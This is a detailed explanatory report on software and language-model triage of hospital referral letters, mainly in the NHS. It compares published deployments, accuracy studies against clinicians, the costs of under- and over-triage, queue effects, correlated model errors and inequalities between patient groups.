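South Tyneside and Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust, in north-east England, receives more than 136,000 referrals a year, including those for suspected cancer. Software robots register them, often overnight when the hospital's systems are less busy. Healthcare Management reports that clinical teams can then review each referral within 48 hours of the GP sending it, and often within 24. The trust, which worked with the suppliers e18 Innovation and SS&C Blue Prism, says this has saved more than 8,000 hours of staff time. The time saved was that of office staff, and clinicians still have as many letters to read as before.

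The same robots book appointments themselves only for lung cancer screening. The national programme invites people aged 55 to 74 who smoke or used to smoke, so there is no referral letter to interpret and no need to decide how urgent each case is. A trust can therefore truthfully say that robots book its patients' appointments while clinicians still triage every referral. The London kidney service that uses referral robots divides the work the same way.

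Other projects aim to help with the clinical decision itself. The University of Oxford won an award to develop CHRONOS, which summarises a mental health patient's record and referral documents and suggests a treatment team. The company Dem Dx won another for software that helps staff triage eye referrals. Both awards paid for development and early testing, so they are not evidence that hospitals now use either product routinely.

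### The Demand Centre in North West London

The NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies under a £330 million contract, brings together data from hospitals' separate computer systems. One of its newer products, the Demand Centre, went live in March 2026. By the end of that month it had helped North West London triage 26,544 referrals, according to a leaked memo by Ming Tang, NHS England's interim chief digital and information officer. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) reported the memo in April.

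The number exceeds a full year of gastroenterology referrals in Lothian. But "supported" could mean that software chooses the clinic and urgency, or only that clinicians do so on a shared screen. Staff had uploaded more than 6,900 of the referrals by hand, about a quarter, so even the delivery of letters was only partly automatic. Tang presented the Demand Centre as part of an AI programme that would "transform triage", but the published extracts from her memo do not show which decisions the software makes or whether a clinician reads each letter.

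National policy calls for clinical review in the first ten specialties covered by the single point of access, which gives some reason to think that clinicians still read the letters. If North West London follows that model, its Demand Centre presumably feeds into clinical review rather than replacing it. NHS England could settle the question by publishing a description of the workflow.

The platform could also help letter-reading software spread. Tang reported that 86% of acute trusts (those that run general hospitals) had adopted it, and she planned to give every trust on the platform access to large language models for local development. A trust could then build its own triage tool without waiting for a national product. The platform's overall benefits are disputed. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported internal NHS data that showed no meaningful difference between trusts that used it and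 those that did not, while a Palantir executive called the article misleading.

### Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses generative AI to summarise referrals. Its Arizona campus receives more than 60,000 a year, many of them as faxes of up to a hundred pages. Two or three people used to go through each fax to find out what it was about. Firman's *Accelerating Hope*, published in the clinic's magazine, explains that since July 2024 software has extracted the main details and written a cover sheet. A member of staff checks the sheet for accuracy and moves the referral to the next step.

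The software also flags urgent cases. Mayo Clinic News Network's *From fear to a phone call in 2 hours* describes a woman with a lump in her armpit whose referral the software flagged. Staff called her within two hours, and doctors later diagnosed stage 3 breast cancer. Both accounts are publicity for the clinic, and neither gives how many urgent patients the software failed to flag.

Firman calls the person who checks the cover sheet an "agent", who may not be a clinician. She doesn't explain whether the agent reads the original pages or only the summary on the cover sheet. Someone who reads only the summary would not notice if the software had left out a worrying sentence on page 60. A hospital could truthfully report that a person checks every referral even though no clinician has read the letter at that stage.

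### The systems compared

The lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that no NHS hospital has removed human review. Hospitals have little reason to advertise such a change, and NHS Lothian could not tell a member of the public how many AI systems it had in development. The table summarises the published accounts.

| System | What the software decides | What it does unattended | When a clinician reads the letter | Status |
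|---|---|---|---|---|
| RITA, Edinburgh | Urgency and next step, for letters that met its criteria | Recorded the decision and started the next step | After the software's decision in the 2020 trial; later practice unpublished | Abandoned by February 2026 |
| NICE desktop assistant, Edinburgh (supplier's account) | Nothing | Nothing during triage | Before choosing the outcome | Current use unknown |
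| Robots, South Tyneside and Sunderland | Nothing clinical | Registers referrals | After registration, before triage | In use, according to an undated report |
| Robots, London kidney service | Nothing clinical | Collects and registers referrals, produces outcome letters | During triage, which clinicians do | In use, according to the service's published account |
| CHRONOS, Oxford | Suggests a mental health team | Nothing documented | Clinical staff make the final choice, in the planned design | Development award; routine use not documented |
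| Demand Centre, North West London | Not published | Not published | Not published | Live since March 2026 |
| Mayo Clinic, United States | Flags urgent cases | Extracts details and writes a cover sheet | Not stated; a member of staff checks the cover sheet | In use since July 2024 |

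## How accurate is it compared with clinicians?

None of the published accounts of these hospital systems gives the share of letters that the software triaged correctly, so the evidence on accuracy comes from research studies. Most researchers ran software on old or invented letters and compared its answers with those of clinicians, so their results are only as reliable as the clinicians' answers.

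### How often clinicians agree with each other

Triage has often been informal. In NICE's *Shared learning database*, a collection of improvement projects, a rheumatology service reports that many different clinicians traditionally prioritised its referrals with no agreed criteria, often at the end of a busy clinic.

Specialists also differ when they have clear categories and time to think. Roberts had four rheumatologists independently triage the same 20 invented letters, using the five categories that run from one day to twelve months. All four chose the same category for half of the letters. Pairs agreed exactly 68% of the time, and kappa across the four was 0.60. On 90% of the letters all four were within one category of each other, but a difference of one category can mean waiting a year instead of three months.

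Agreement on where to send patients can be lower still. Shorthouse, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement and consistency in the triaging of musculoskeletal primary care referrals*, gave five real referrals to 29 physiotherapists at Guy's and St Thomas' in London. All had trained in the department's written triage rules and chose between ten outcomes, such as the hand clinic or a return to the GP. Kappa was 0.385, and senior staff agreed with each other little more than junior staff did.

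The average covers large differences between the letters. For a hand injury, 83% of the physiotherapists chose the answer an experienced colleague had set in advance, but only 17% did for an older adult's knee pain. Shorthouse and colleagues suggest that letters like the one about the hand injury are good candidates for automation. They think several of the clinics could reasonably have treated the patient with knee pain, so they do not see the disagreement over that letter as simple error.

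Clinicians who agree with each other can still be wrong. In Graydon and Thompson's *Triage of referrals to an outpatient rheumatology clinic* (2008), a rheumatologist graded the urgency of every new referral from the letter. According to Roberts's summary, the grade changed in almost half of cases once the specialist had seen the patient, and the letter-based grade was too low for about one in six of the truly urgent patients. That implies a sensitivity of roughly 83% for a specialist reading letters in one clinic. Some of those misses were probably unavoidable, since neither a person nor a program can find a symptom that the GP left out.

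The 83% figure is a rough benchmark at best. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reports a kappa of just 0.22 between two ophthalmologists judging urgency in an emergency eye clinic, perhaps partly because the categories were narrow. Human accuracy varies with the specialty, the categories and the quality of the letters, so any fair test of software has to hold these constant.

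### What counts as the right answer

If two equally good consultants agree on 68% of letters, a program that copied one of them perfectly would score only 68% against the other. Scoring a program against past decisions also penalises it for correcting human mistakes and rewards it for repeating them.

In a Queensland study of ear, nose and throat referrals, Abdel-Hafez and colleagues compared their software's three urgency categories with those that hospital clinicians had originally given the letters. The categories matched 53.8% of the time, which is a weak result because putting every letter in the least urgent category would have matched about 44%. The team warns, however, that the figure does not measure accuracy. The state's written criteria put every adult with a lump in the head or neck in the most urgent category. The software did this for all 101 such letters, but clinicians had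 put 22 of them in the middle category and 2 in the lowest, so those 24 counted against the software even though it had matched the criteria.

The criteria can be wrong too. Abdel-Hafez and colleagues list several reasons clinicians departed from them, including a shortage of appointments, poor letters, the patient's other illnesses and personal judgment. A clinician who read that a lump had not changed in 20 years might have had a good reason to let the patient wait.

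Researchers can ask several experts to agree on an answer instead of relying on one reader's past decision. This removes some individual mistakes, but the experts still see only the letter. Using later diagnoses avoids that limit, but a diagnosis does not by itself show how urgently the patient needed to be seen. Two people with rheumatoid arthritis may differ in how soon they need an appointment, and a consultant who books a doubtful case into an early clinic as a precaution has not made a mistake if the patient turns out to be well.

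*The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage* (Foley, Hession and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a review of studies published up to May 2026, and the results are not yet available. The team plans to treat each study's accuracy as agreement with that study's own standard, not as a number that applies to other clinics.

### The studies up to early 2024

The 2026 review by Lim Fung and colleagues is somewhat dated because its search ended in February 2024. The ten studies it covers mostly used classifiers trained on a few hundred or a few thousand letters, and eight used only past records. The reviewers rated four studies at high risk of bias in how the researchers developed their models, meaning the design could easily have distorted the results. They rated four others as unclear and two as low risk. No study examined whether the software did worse for particular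 groups of patients.

Lim Fung and colleagues conclude that automated triage tools can be about as accurate as manual triage. This seems too generous, because several of the best scores came from other tasks, such as deciding whether a brain scan was justified or whether a Chilean public health guarantee covered the patient's condition. Only three of the ten studies tried to predict urgency.

### Choosing the department

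Software does fairly well at choosing between broad specialties. In one reviewed study, Aakre built a classifier that chose between 28 specialties, using 8,169 labelled appointment requests to an American medical centre, plus others that software had labelled. It reached an F1 score of 0.775, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a program's choices that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The labels were better than most because clinicians had updated them after seeing the patients. But the patients had written the requests themselves, so a GP's letter might be easier or harder to classify.

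The same kind of software is less accurate when the options overlap. Fudickar and colleagues, also in the review, tried to sort 1,009 patients with low back pain among four kinds of treatment and reached an F1 of only 0.535. For hip and knee pain, Spasic and Button's accuracy ranged from 57% for a review appointment to 97% for a nutritionist. If few patients needed a nutritionist, though, a program that never suggested one would have scored almost as well.

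Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared software with people directly in *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* In China, patients can go to a hospital department without seeing a GP, so many need help choosing one. The team asked people and programs to pick the right department out of 35, based on 612 written conversations in which patients described their symptoms to an AI system.

| Who chose the department | Share correct |
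|---|---|
| Doctors | 87% |
| Nurses | 85% |
| Best language model | 82% |
| Older type of classifier | 76% |
| People without medical training | 55% |

The gap between the best model and the nurses is small, and models have improved since. However, the team started with 1,000 conversations and dropped those on which two doctors disagreed about the department, so the test left out many of the cases where a wrong choice is most likely. Liu and colleagues also found that language models became more accurate when they could ask the patient further questions, which a program reading a GP's letter cannot do.

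Under the single point of access, English hospitals increasingly have to choose between clinics, tests and written advice within a specialty that the GP has usually already picked. This task is more like the one the London physiotherapists disagreed on than like choosing between 35 departments.

### Judging urgency with classifiers

The three reviewed studies that predicted urgency had much worse results. Guzman and colleagues used British letters to a spinal surgery department, and Tan and colleagues used Australian letters about eye problems. The third is the Queensland study.

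| Study | Letters | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman and colleagues, 2021 | 413 | Clinicians' labels | 48.6% | 75% |
| Tan and colleagues, 2021 | 208, of which 52 in the final test | Senior nurses' labels | 69% | 96% |
| Abdel-Hafez and colleagues, 2023 | 17,378 | Past triage | 62% for the most urgent of three categories | Not reported |

The spinal classifier missed more than half of the urgent patients and marked a quarter of the others as urgent. Tan's program did better at separating urgent letters from the rest, getting 81% right overall, but its accuracy fell to 65% when it had to choose between three levels of urgency. All three sensitivities are below the rheumatologist's, which was roughly 83% when reading letters. The specialties and standards differ too much for an exact comparison, but none of these programs was accurate enough to work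 alone.

### Predicting what the specialist will find

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving triaging from primary care into secondary care*, built software for the Royal Berkshire trust in Reading to separate inflammatory arthritis from other joint problems. They trained one model on GP letters and another on blood results, each with data from more than a thousand patients. Only 119 patients had both a letter and blood results. The team used about two-thirds of these to decide how to combine the two models, then tested the combined software on the remaining 40 or so. It was right for 82% of them, with a margin of 12 percentage points either way. Lim Fung and colleagues report that this test had 79 patients, but that appears to be the number used to decide how to combine the models, since a test on 40 patients would produce a 12-point margin.

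Wang and colleagues then compared the software with the hospital's clinicians on 88 other patients, judging both against the diagnosis the clinic later recorded. The software was right for 81% and the clinicians for 78%, a difference of two or three patients. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so either could be better. The team also averaged its figures over patients with and without arthritis, so they don't show how many arthritis patients each missed.

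Maarseveen and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they had 8,044 Dutch letters and tested the software in clinics that were not involved in its training. Their main measure is the area under the curve. This is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen letter from a patient who turned out to have rheumatoid arthritis than to one from a patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

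For rheumatoid arthritis, the software scored 0.78 in the two clinics that supplied the training letters and slightly lower, 0.74, in the other ten. This means it ranked about three pairs in four correctly. It scored 0.81 for fibromyalgia, but only 0.63 for predicting which patients would stay under a rheumatologist's care for more than three months.

The area under the curve measures only ranking, so the result in practice depends on the cut-off. In the main test set, 100 of the 1,225 letters came from patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and the cut-off of 0.08 caught 71 of them. It excluded about two-thirds of the other patients, so it must have wrongly flagged around 370. (The paper reports this two-thirds figure as a negative predictive value, but with so few cases of the disease it can only be the specificity.) About one flagged letter in six would have been a true case. Flagging could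 help staff decide which letters to read first, but leaving the rest unread would be dangerous because they included 29 patients with the disease.

Maarseveen and colleagues also compared the software's ranking with the order in which the clinics had seen patients. Of the 61 letters that the software ranked highest, 28 were for patients with rheumatoid arthritis, compared with 8 of the first 61 in the real queue. But the typical patient in this group waited only a week, so the clinics had little need to sort their queue, and the software may have outperformed an order that nobody had chosen on medical grounds.

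In a sample of letters that a rheumatologist checked, GPs had not suspected the disease in 62% of the patients who had it. The software still tended to give those patients higher scores, so it was not just copying the GPs' suspicions. GPs were much better at predicting who would need long-term care, partly because they sometimes explicitly ask the specialist to take over the patient's care.

There were too few letters to train models for rare diseases. This is a serious gap in rheumatology, where some of the most dangerous conditions are rare. Giant cell arteritis, for example, inflames the arteries and can cause permanent blindness within days.

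### Language models and 20 invented letters

Roberts tested how well models judge how long a patient can safely wait, the ability the older classifiers lacked most. A rheumatologist who had triaged thousands of real referrals wrote the 20 letters to cover everything from emergencies to routine problems. The four specialists graded the letters independently, then agreed on a final answer for each. For 8 of the 20, they accepted two neighbouring categories, and a model got the mark for choosing either.

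In July 2026, 23 language models read each of the 20 letters three times under each of the two prompts, giving 2,760 answers. A model was counted as right about a letter if at least two of its three answers matched the specialists'. The best models were right about 18 letters. Larger and more expensive models tended to do better with the simple prompt, but this advantage disappeared with the advanced prompt. The typical gap between a model's accuracy and the average also fell, from about 12 percentage points to about 5, which is equivalent to one letter.

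The best score is 90%, but the test used only 20 letters. Getting 18 out of 20 right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 70% to 97% (95% confidence interval). Picking the best of 23 models also inflates the score. If every model had a true accuracy of 80%, about five of them would be expected to score 18 or more by chance.

The models' 90% is not directly comparable with the 68% agreement between pairs of rheumatologists. The models had to match a final answer that the specialists had discussed, with two answers allowed for 8 of the letters, while the 68% counts exact matches between individuals before any discussion. A fair comparison would score each rheumatologist against an answer agreed by the other three, under the same rules. Roberts did not do this and states that the study did not test human triage. The paper's claim that the models perform about as well as people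 rests on older studies of other clinics.

Some models also under-triaged patients, including some that otherwise scored well with the advanced prompt. A score of 18 could mean that two patients were seen earlier than necessary or that two waited too long, which is much worse. Roberts recommends that any real system err towards over-triage, with a clinician reviewing the most urgent categories and regular audits of under-triage. The clinician's review alone would not catch under-triaged patients, because their letters would be among the less urgent ones.

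### What the advanced prompt asked for

The advanced prompt told the models to keep patients waiting for as long as possible "without risking death or damage to a vital organ". The specialists instead chose the longest wait that avoided death or permanent damage of any kind. Finger joints are not vital organs, so a model could follow the prompt literally and still make the woman in the invented letter, who has new rheumatoid arthritis, wait so long that she loses the use of her hands.

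The examples in the prompt prevent this because they give a maximum wait of three months for poorly controlled inflammatory arthritis, which effectively overrules the general instruction. For a disease that the examples do not mention, the model has only the general instruction. The prompt also has no example for the seven-day category.

The examples may also have given away some of the answers. Roberts found that 17 of the 20 letters shared at least a broad diagnosis with an example, but points out that in five cases matching the letter to the example would have produced the wrong urgency. In two of these, GPs put a suddenly swollen joint down to crystals, as in gout, but the specialists graded both patients as emergencies because an infection was still possible. A model that scored 18 must have got at least three of the five right, so it was doing more than matching. Matching could still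 have helped with many of the other letters.

The instruction to be "ruthless" in ignoring pain is harder to judge. It has some justification, because GPs describe pain in very different ways and a patient with a persuasive GP should not be seen before a sicker one. But pain is also evidence about the disease. Sudden severe pain in one joint, for example, is a reason to suspect infection. A more careful prompt could let the model use pain to identify the disease and tell it how much weight to give suffering when setting the waiting time.

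The test could not show whether patients would be worse off under this rule. The specialists were also looking for the longest safe wait, so a model that did not account for a patient's suffering might not score any lower. A hospital that gave more weight to pain, or to a patient's risk of losing a job, would need different correct answers, and the same models might score lower against those answers.

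The prompt also limited the models to considering only the rheumatological condition, which for the woman with swollen knuckles means ignoring her looser stools. A model could therefore score full marks for urgency without mentioning a possible sign of bowel cancer.

### Other specialties and real patients

Results from one specialty may not hold in another. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 invented referrals about the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets. Two surgeons had sorted the referrals into four categories, with waits from two days to a year. The best model chose the surgeons' category for 41% of the referrals. The worst did so for 24%, about what random guessing would give if the four categories were equally common.

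Many of the errors were small. Weighted kappa, which counts small errors as less serious than large ones, ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 for the models. The four rheumatologists reached 0.79 with each other on a similar measure. The paper's results are contradictory on whether the models mostly overestimated or underestimated urgency, so only the agreement figures are worth using.

Roberts's test also included versions of three of these models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores may differ because of the specialty, the short prompt that Paris and colleagues used, or the two answers that Roberts accepted for some letters. Whatever the reason, a hospital cannot use a model's score in one clinic as a guide to its accuracy in another.

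Invented letters probably also make the software look more accurate than it is. Their writers decide in advance what is wrong with the patient and usually include the facts a reader needs. Real GPs may leave out a blood result or mention the main problem only after a long account of old medical history. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven language models with doctors on 39,375 real patients at a Greek emergency department. The best models matched the doctors' urgency level 61.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47. Emergency triage differs from triaging referral letters, and the models are no longer the newest, but the modest result is hard to dismiss because the test was so large.

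The strongest evidence would come from running software on new letters as they arrive and then following the patients, but there is little such evidence. Commenting on a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, Basu (2026) notes that most clinical tests of language models are simulations in which the output cannot affect a real patient. Even the Royal Berkshire pilot, which ran in the summer of 2022, compared accuracy using patients from the previous autumn and winter.

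Villena and colleagues ran their software in a working hospital in Chile, and Lim Fung and colleagues rate the study as the closest to routine use. Over seven months, the software helped staff find 87 misclassified referrals among 4,472 (about 2%), so software can catch errors that people make. These errors concerned whether a public guarantee covered the patient's condition, not how urgently the patient needed to be seen. The count also excludes any mistakes that the software missed.

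The most useful evidence for the NHS may be the results of RITA's parallel run in Edinburgh, which neither NHS England nor Deloitte appears to have published.

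## What does a wrong decision cost, and who bears it?

An accuracy figure counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others, and the patient harmed is not always the one being referred.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | What it costs | How it usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong department | The patient waits twice and another patient loses an appointment | A specialist notices when reading the letter or meeting the patient |
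| Urgency too low | The illness may progress while the patient waits | The patient gets worse, or finally reaches a specialist |
| Urgency too high | Other patients wait longer | The specialist notices at the appointment |
| Wrongful return to the GP | The patient gets no specialist assessment and the GP has to start again | The GP objects, or the patient comes back in a worse state |
| Letter lost between systems | Nobody is dealing with the patient | The patient or the GP asks what has happened |

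Over-triage is the easiest error to spot, because the patient arrives within days or weeks and the specialist can see that the case wasn't urgent. Staff also discover a referral to the wrong department when the patient arrives, though for a routine referral that may be months away. An under-triaged letter looks like the thousands that the software correctly marked as routine, so the error goes unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

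Complaints from a hospital's own staff give a skewed picture of triage errors. Consultants will complain about patients in their urgent clinics who are fairly well, but they won't see the under-triaged patients, who are still at home. A manager who adjusts the software in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less cautious. The hospital has to look for the hidden errors, for instance by having clinicians read a sample of the letters marked routine.

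A wrongful return should be more visible, since the GP gets the letter back and knows the patient. But GPs told HSSIB that they felt "helpless" when they kept referring someone and received only advice. Human reviewers also wrongly return referrals. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* (Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) tested a program in Brazil that either authorised a referral or asked for more information. The program was only moderately accurate, but it outperformed the human gatekeepers by nearly 20%, mainly because of its higher specificity.

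A letter can go missing without anyone misjudging it. HSSIB heard that e-RS does not alert users when a hospital has replied to or declined a referral. Some GPs send themselves reminders to follow patients up, and some services keep spreadsheets outside the system as a safeguard.

### Three patients

HSSIB's August 2026 investigation describes three cases in which referrals were delayed, wrongly returned or lost. It reports no AI in any of them, so they are evidence of how referral failures can harm patients, but not of how software behaves.

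The first patient was a 27-year-old man with epilepsy, whose hospital neurology team had discharged him in 2020 after 14 months without a seizure. According to the coroner's report, *Andrew Ewin-Ripp* (Persaud, 2024), he told his GP in August 2022 that he had had four seizures that year, and on 9 August the GP asked a neurology team for advice. The GP had received no answer by 4 September, so he or she sent the man's former team an urgent request for an appointment and for advice about his medication. Nobody had triaged the request by 1 November, eight weeks later, when the man had a seizure at home. He died on 4 November.

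HSSIB presents the death as an example of harm linked to advice and guidance, but Persaud found no evidence that the patient's care had contributed to it. Faster triage might not have brought him an early appointment, because the trust's neurology patients were waiting about nine months. A prompt reading of the letter is more likely to have changed the advice about medication, which would not have needed an appointment.

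In the second case, a GP suspected skin cancer and referred the patient several times through a local pathway that made an advice request compulsory. Each time, the reply was advice based on a photograph. More than six months passed before a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which was by then more advanced than when the GP first suspected it. HSSIB gives only the GP's account of this case, but its investigators also found compulsory advice steps on other pathways that can include suspected cancer.

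In the third case, a GP asked urologists for advice about blood in a patient's urine, and they converted the request into a clinic referral. The clinic then decided that the GP should do more tests and, if necessary, refer the patient again for suspected cancer. While processing this decision, the hospital accidentally cancelled the referral and told neither the GP nor the patient. Six months later the patient sought help again, was found to have cancer of the womb lining (endometrial cancer), and needed major surgery. Urologists do not normally treat that cancer, so the patient may also have been referred to the wrong department.

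Nobody knows how common such cases are. HSSIB searched almost 494,000 incident records from 2023 to 2025 in the national safety database and found 25 in which advice and guidance may have contributed to actual or potential physical harm. In the one severe case, a patient who kept collapsing had a bleed inside the skull while waiting for cardiologists to respond. There were 8.5 million advice requests in those years, so the 25 records amount to about three per million, which is far too low to believe. Hospitals and mental health services filed all 25 reports, and clinicians told HSSIB about many more incidents than the database contained.

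### The cost of errors in 100,000 letters

Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 referral letters a year, of which 3,000 (3%) are urgent. Its triage software has a sensitivity of 95%, well above that of older urgency classifiers, and a specificity of 90%. The software correctly flags 2,850 of the urgent letters but classifies the other 150 as routine. It also wrongly flags 9,700 of the 97,000 non-urgent letters as urgent.

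The software is right about 90% of the time, whereas calling every letter routine would be right 97% of the time. To compare the two properly, the hospital has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. This table counts each unnecessary upgrade as 1 and each missed urgent patient as 50:

| Policy | Urgent patients missed | Patients moved up unnecessarily | Accuracy | Total cost |
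|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the software | 150 | 9,700 | 90% | 17,200 |
| Call every letter routine | 3,000 | 0 | 97% | 150,000 |
| Call every letter urgent | 0 | 97,000 | 3% | 97,000 |

The least accurate policy has a lower weighted error total than the most accurate one, and the software's total is lower than both. The software would still do better than calling everything routine if a missed patient counted for only four times as much as an unnecessary upgrade. The break-even weight is about 3.4, which is the software's 9,700 unnecessary upgrades divided by the 2,850 urgent patients it catches.

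The same reasoning gives a rule for each letter. Let p be the probability that the patient is urgent, C_under the cost of filing an urgent patient as routine, and C_over the cost of moving up someone who could have waited. Marking the letter urgent is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Marking it routine has an expected cost of p × C_under. Urgent is the cheaper choice when

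(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

With a cost ratio of 50 to 1, the cut is 1/51, or just under 2%. In this hospital 3% of all letters are urgent, so a letter with no useful information would have a probability of 3% and would go in the urgent queue. The program may call a letter routine only if the letter contains good evidence that the patient can wait.

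Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. A threshold of 50%, a common default for classifiers, treats the two errors as equally bad. The 8% threshold that the Dutch rheumatology team used makes sense if missing a case is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. There is no agreed ratio for referral letters, and a single one could hardly suit both a slowly worsening hip and an inflamed artery that threatens a patient's sight. The probabilities also have to be calibrated.

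### When the urgent clinics are full

The rule treats the harm from over-triage as fixed, but that harm grows as clinics fill up. The invented hospital receives about 58 truly urgent letters a week and might reserve 70 urgent slots for them. The software marks about 241 letters a week as urgent, so the urgent queue grows by 171 patients a week. After four weeks, the queue holds almost ten weeks' worth of appointments. If the clinic sees patients in order of arrival, a correctly identified urgent patient who joins then will wait nearly ten weeks, mostly behind people who did not need an urgent appointment.

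The hospital could instead take 171 slots a week from its routine clinics. The urgent patients whom the software identified would be safe, but everyone in the routine queue would wait longer. Over-triage can therefore make under-triage more dangerous, because that queue includes the 150 urgent patients a year whom the software missed.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled this effect for brain scans. The team, from the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a moderately busy radiologist whose software moved suspected strokes caused by a blocked artery to the front of the queue. As the software flagged more scans, the time saved for patients with blocked arteries increased until about 20% of scans without a blockage were wrongly flagged. At that point, patients with a type of bleed the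 software did not look for were delayed by less than about 15 minutes. With more false alarms, the time saved for blocked arteries shrank and the delay for bleeds grew to about 50 minutes. Delays also grew as the radiologist got busier.

*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports a larger effect in a simulation of a busy outpatient department. An AI system upgraded about 111 of the 161 patients whose symptoms looked minor, and the high-urgency group grew from 36 to about 178. The average wait in that group was 52 minutes, compared with 1 minute under a simple rule-based system. High-urgency patients would have waited 32 minutes if the department had seen everyone in order of arrival. The paper treats the upgrades as correct, and the high-urgency groups contain different patients, so these figures don't measure harm from mistakes. They do show that a high-priority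 label does much less to shorten waits when half the patients have one.

When clinics are full, giving an urgent slot to a patient who doesn't need it does more harm, so a hospital may want to raise the threshold so that fewer patients count as urgent. But the routine queue is also longest then, so each urgent patient wrongly sent to it waits longer. If both harms grow together, the best threshold may hardly move.

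### One mistake made many times

Suppose ten consultants share the letters and each misses 5% of the urgent ones, more or less at random. Together they miss 150 patients a year, the same number as the software. But the software's 150 may all be the same kind of patient, such as those whose GP mentioned an alarming symptom in the last line of a letter about something else. Those patients would have no chance of an urgent appointment with the software, compared with a 95% chance if a consultant read the letter.

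Resubmitting a referral also helps less when a program does the triage. If two consultants each have a 5% chance of missing a patient, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same patient is 0.25%. A GP who resubmits a letter to the same program will probably get the same answer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

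A patient whose referral is wrongly triaged may get the same result at another hospital, even if it uses a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, so this overlap may persist as the software improves.

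Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that shared errors can concentrate harm on the same people or groups across many decision-makers. If several trusts bought similar triage software, a patient with an unusual presentation might be triaged wrongly at all of them.

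None of these studies used referral letters, and they probably exaggerate the difference between automated systems and people. Consultants have similar training, and two of them reading the same poor letter may well miss the same thing. A system run by humans gave the patient with melanoma the same kind of wrong answer several times. Repeated errors are also much easier to trace than 150 unrelated lapses by ten consultants. Once somebody finds the pattern, the hospital can correct it for every future patient and search its old letters for others with the same problem.

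### The harm that slow reading does

A fair comparison also counts what happens to patients while letters wait for a clinician. HSSIB accepts that delays in reaching specialists are already harming people, and it found suspected skin cancer requests that had gone more than six months without a reply. Some doctors who handle both referrals and advice requests read the referrals first because they assume those are more urgent. Roberts adds that specialists lose an hour of treating patients for every hour they spend on triage.

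The time saved by automated triage depends on how quickly clinicians already read referral letters. If each of the 150 urgent patients the software misses waits 20 weeks too long, the added delay totals 3,000 weeks. If letters normally sit unread for two weeks, instant triage saves two weeks for each of the 2,850 urgent patients it catches, or 5,700 weeks. If clinicians already read urgent letters within two days, it saves only about 800 weeks.

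This sum is too generous to clinicians because it leaves out the urgent patients they would miss. With roughly the 83% sensitivity of the rheumatologist in the earlier study, they would miss about 510 of the 3,000. On the other hand, adding up weeks counts ten two-week waits the same as one twenty-week wait, although the single long wait is probably worse for many serious illnesses.

A hospital could also get much of the benefit of speed while still having a person read every letter. Software that put the most worrying letters first might have brought the epilepsy patient's urgent request to a neurologist in September. His case strongly supports reading letters sooner, but gives less support for removing human review.

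### Whose letters go wrong

Software with a sensitivity of 95% can perform much worse for some groups of patients. If it misses 4% of urgent cases in nine-tenths of the population and 14% in the remaining tenth, its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but the smaller group accounts for 42 of every 150 missed patients, more than a quarter.

The referral-letter studies that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed did not check for differences between patient groups, so the best evidence comes from the existing human system and from tests of language models on other medical tasks. *AI Triage in Primary Care* suggests that poorer people, ethnic minorities and displaced patients do worse in telephone and digital triage, but notes that quantitative data are still sparse.

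Referrals are already unequal in the human system. *Trends and inequalities in advice and guidance versus direct referral* (Mason, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 16.3 million UK patients from 2015 to 2023. In the least deprived fifth, 62.9% had a direct referral on record and 4.5% had an advice request, compared with 58.7% and 3.6% in the most deprived fifth. White patients also had more of both than Asian or Black patients. These percentages are not adjusted for age, and older people have more referrals.

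People from minority ethnic and more deprived groups were more likely to have a direct referral after an advice request. Mason and colleagues see this as a possible sign of delay, since these patients eventually needed a specialist. But the records cannot show whether the original advice was wrong or the patient's condition had changed. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* reports that in one American emergency department, Black and Hispanic patients and those who preferred a language other than English waited longer to see a doctor.

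A classifier trained on past decisions can learn this kind of pattern even if its developers remove ethnicity from the data. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes algorithms that used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for illness. They under-triaged Black patients because unequal access to care had distorted spending on their care.

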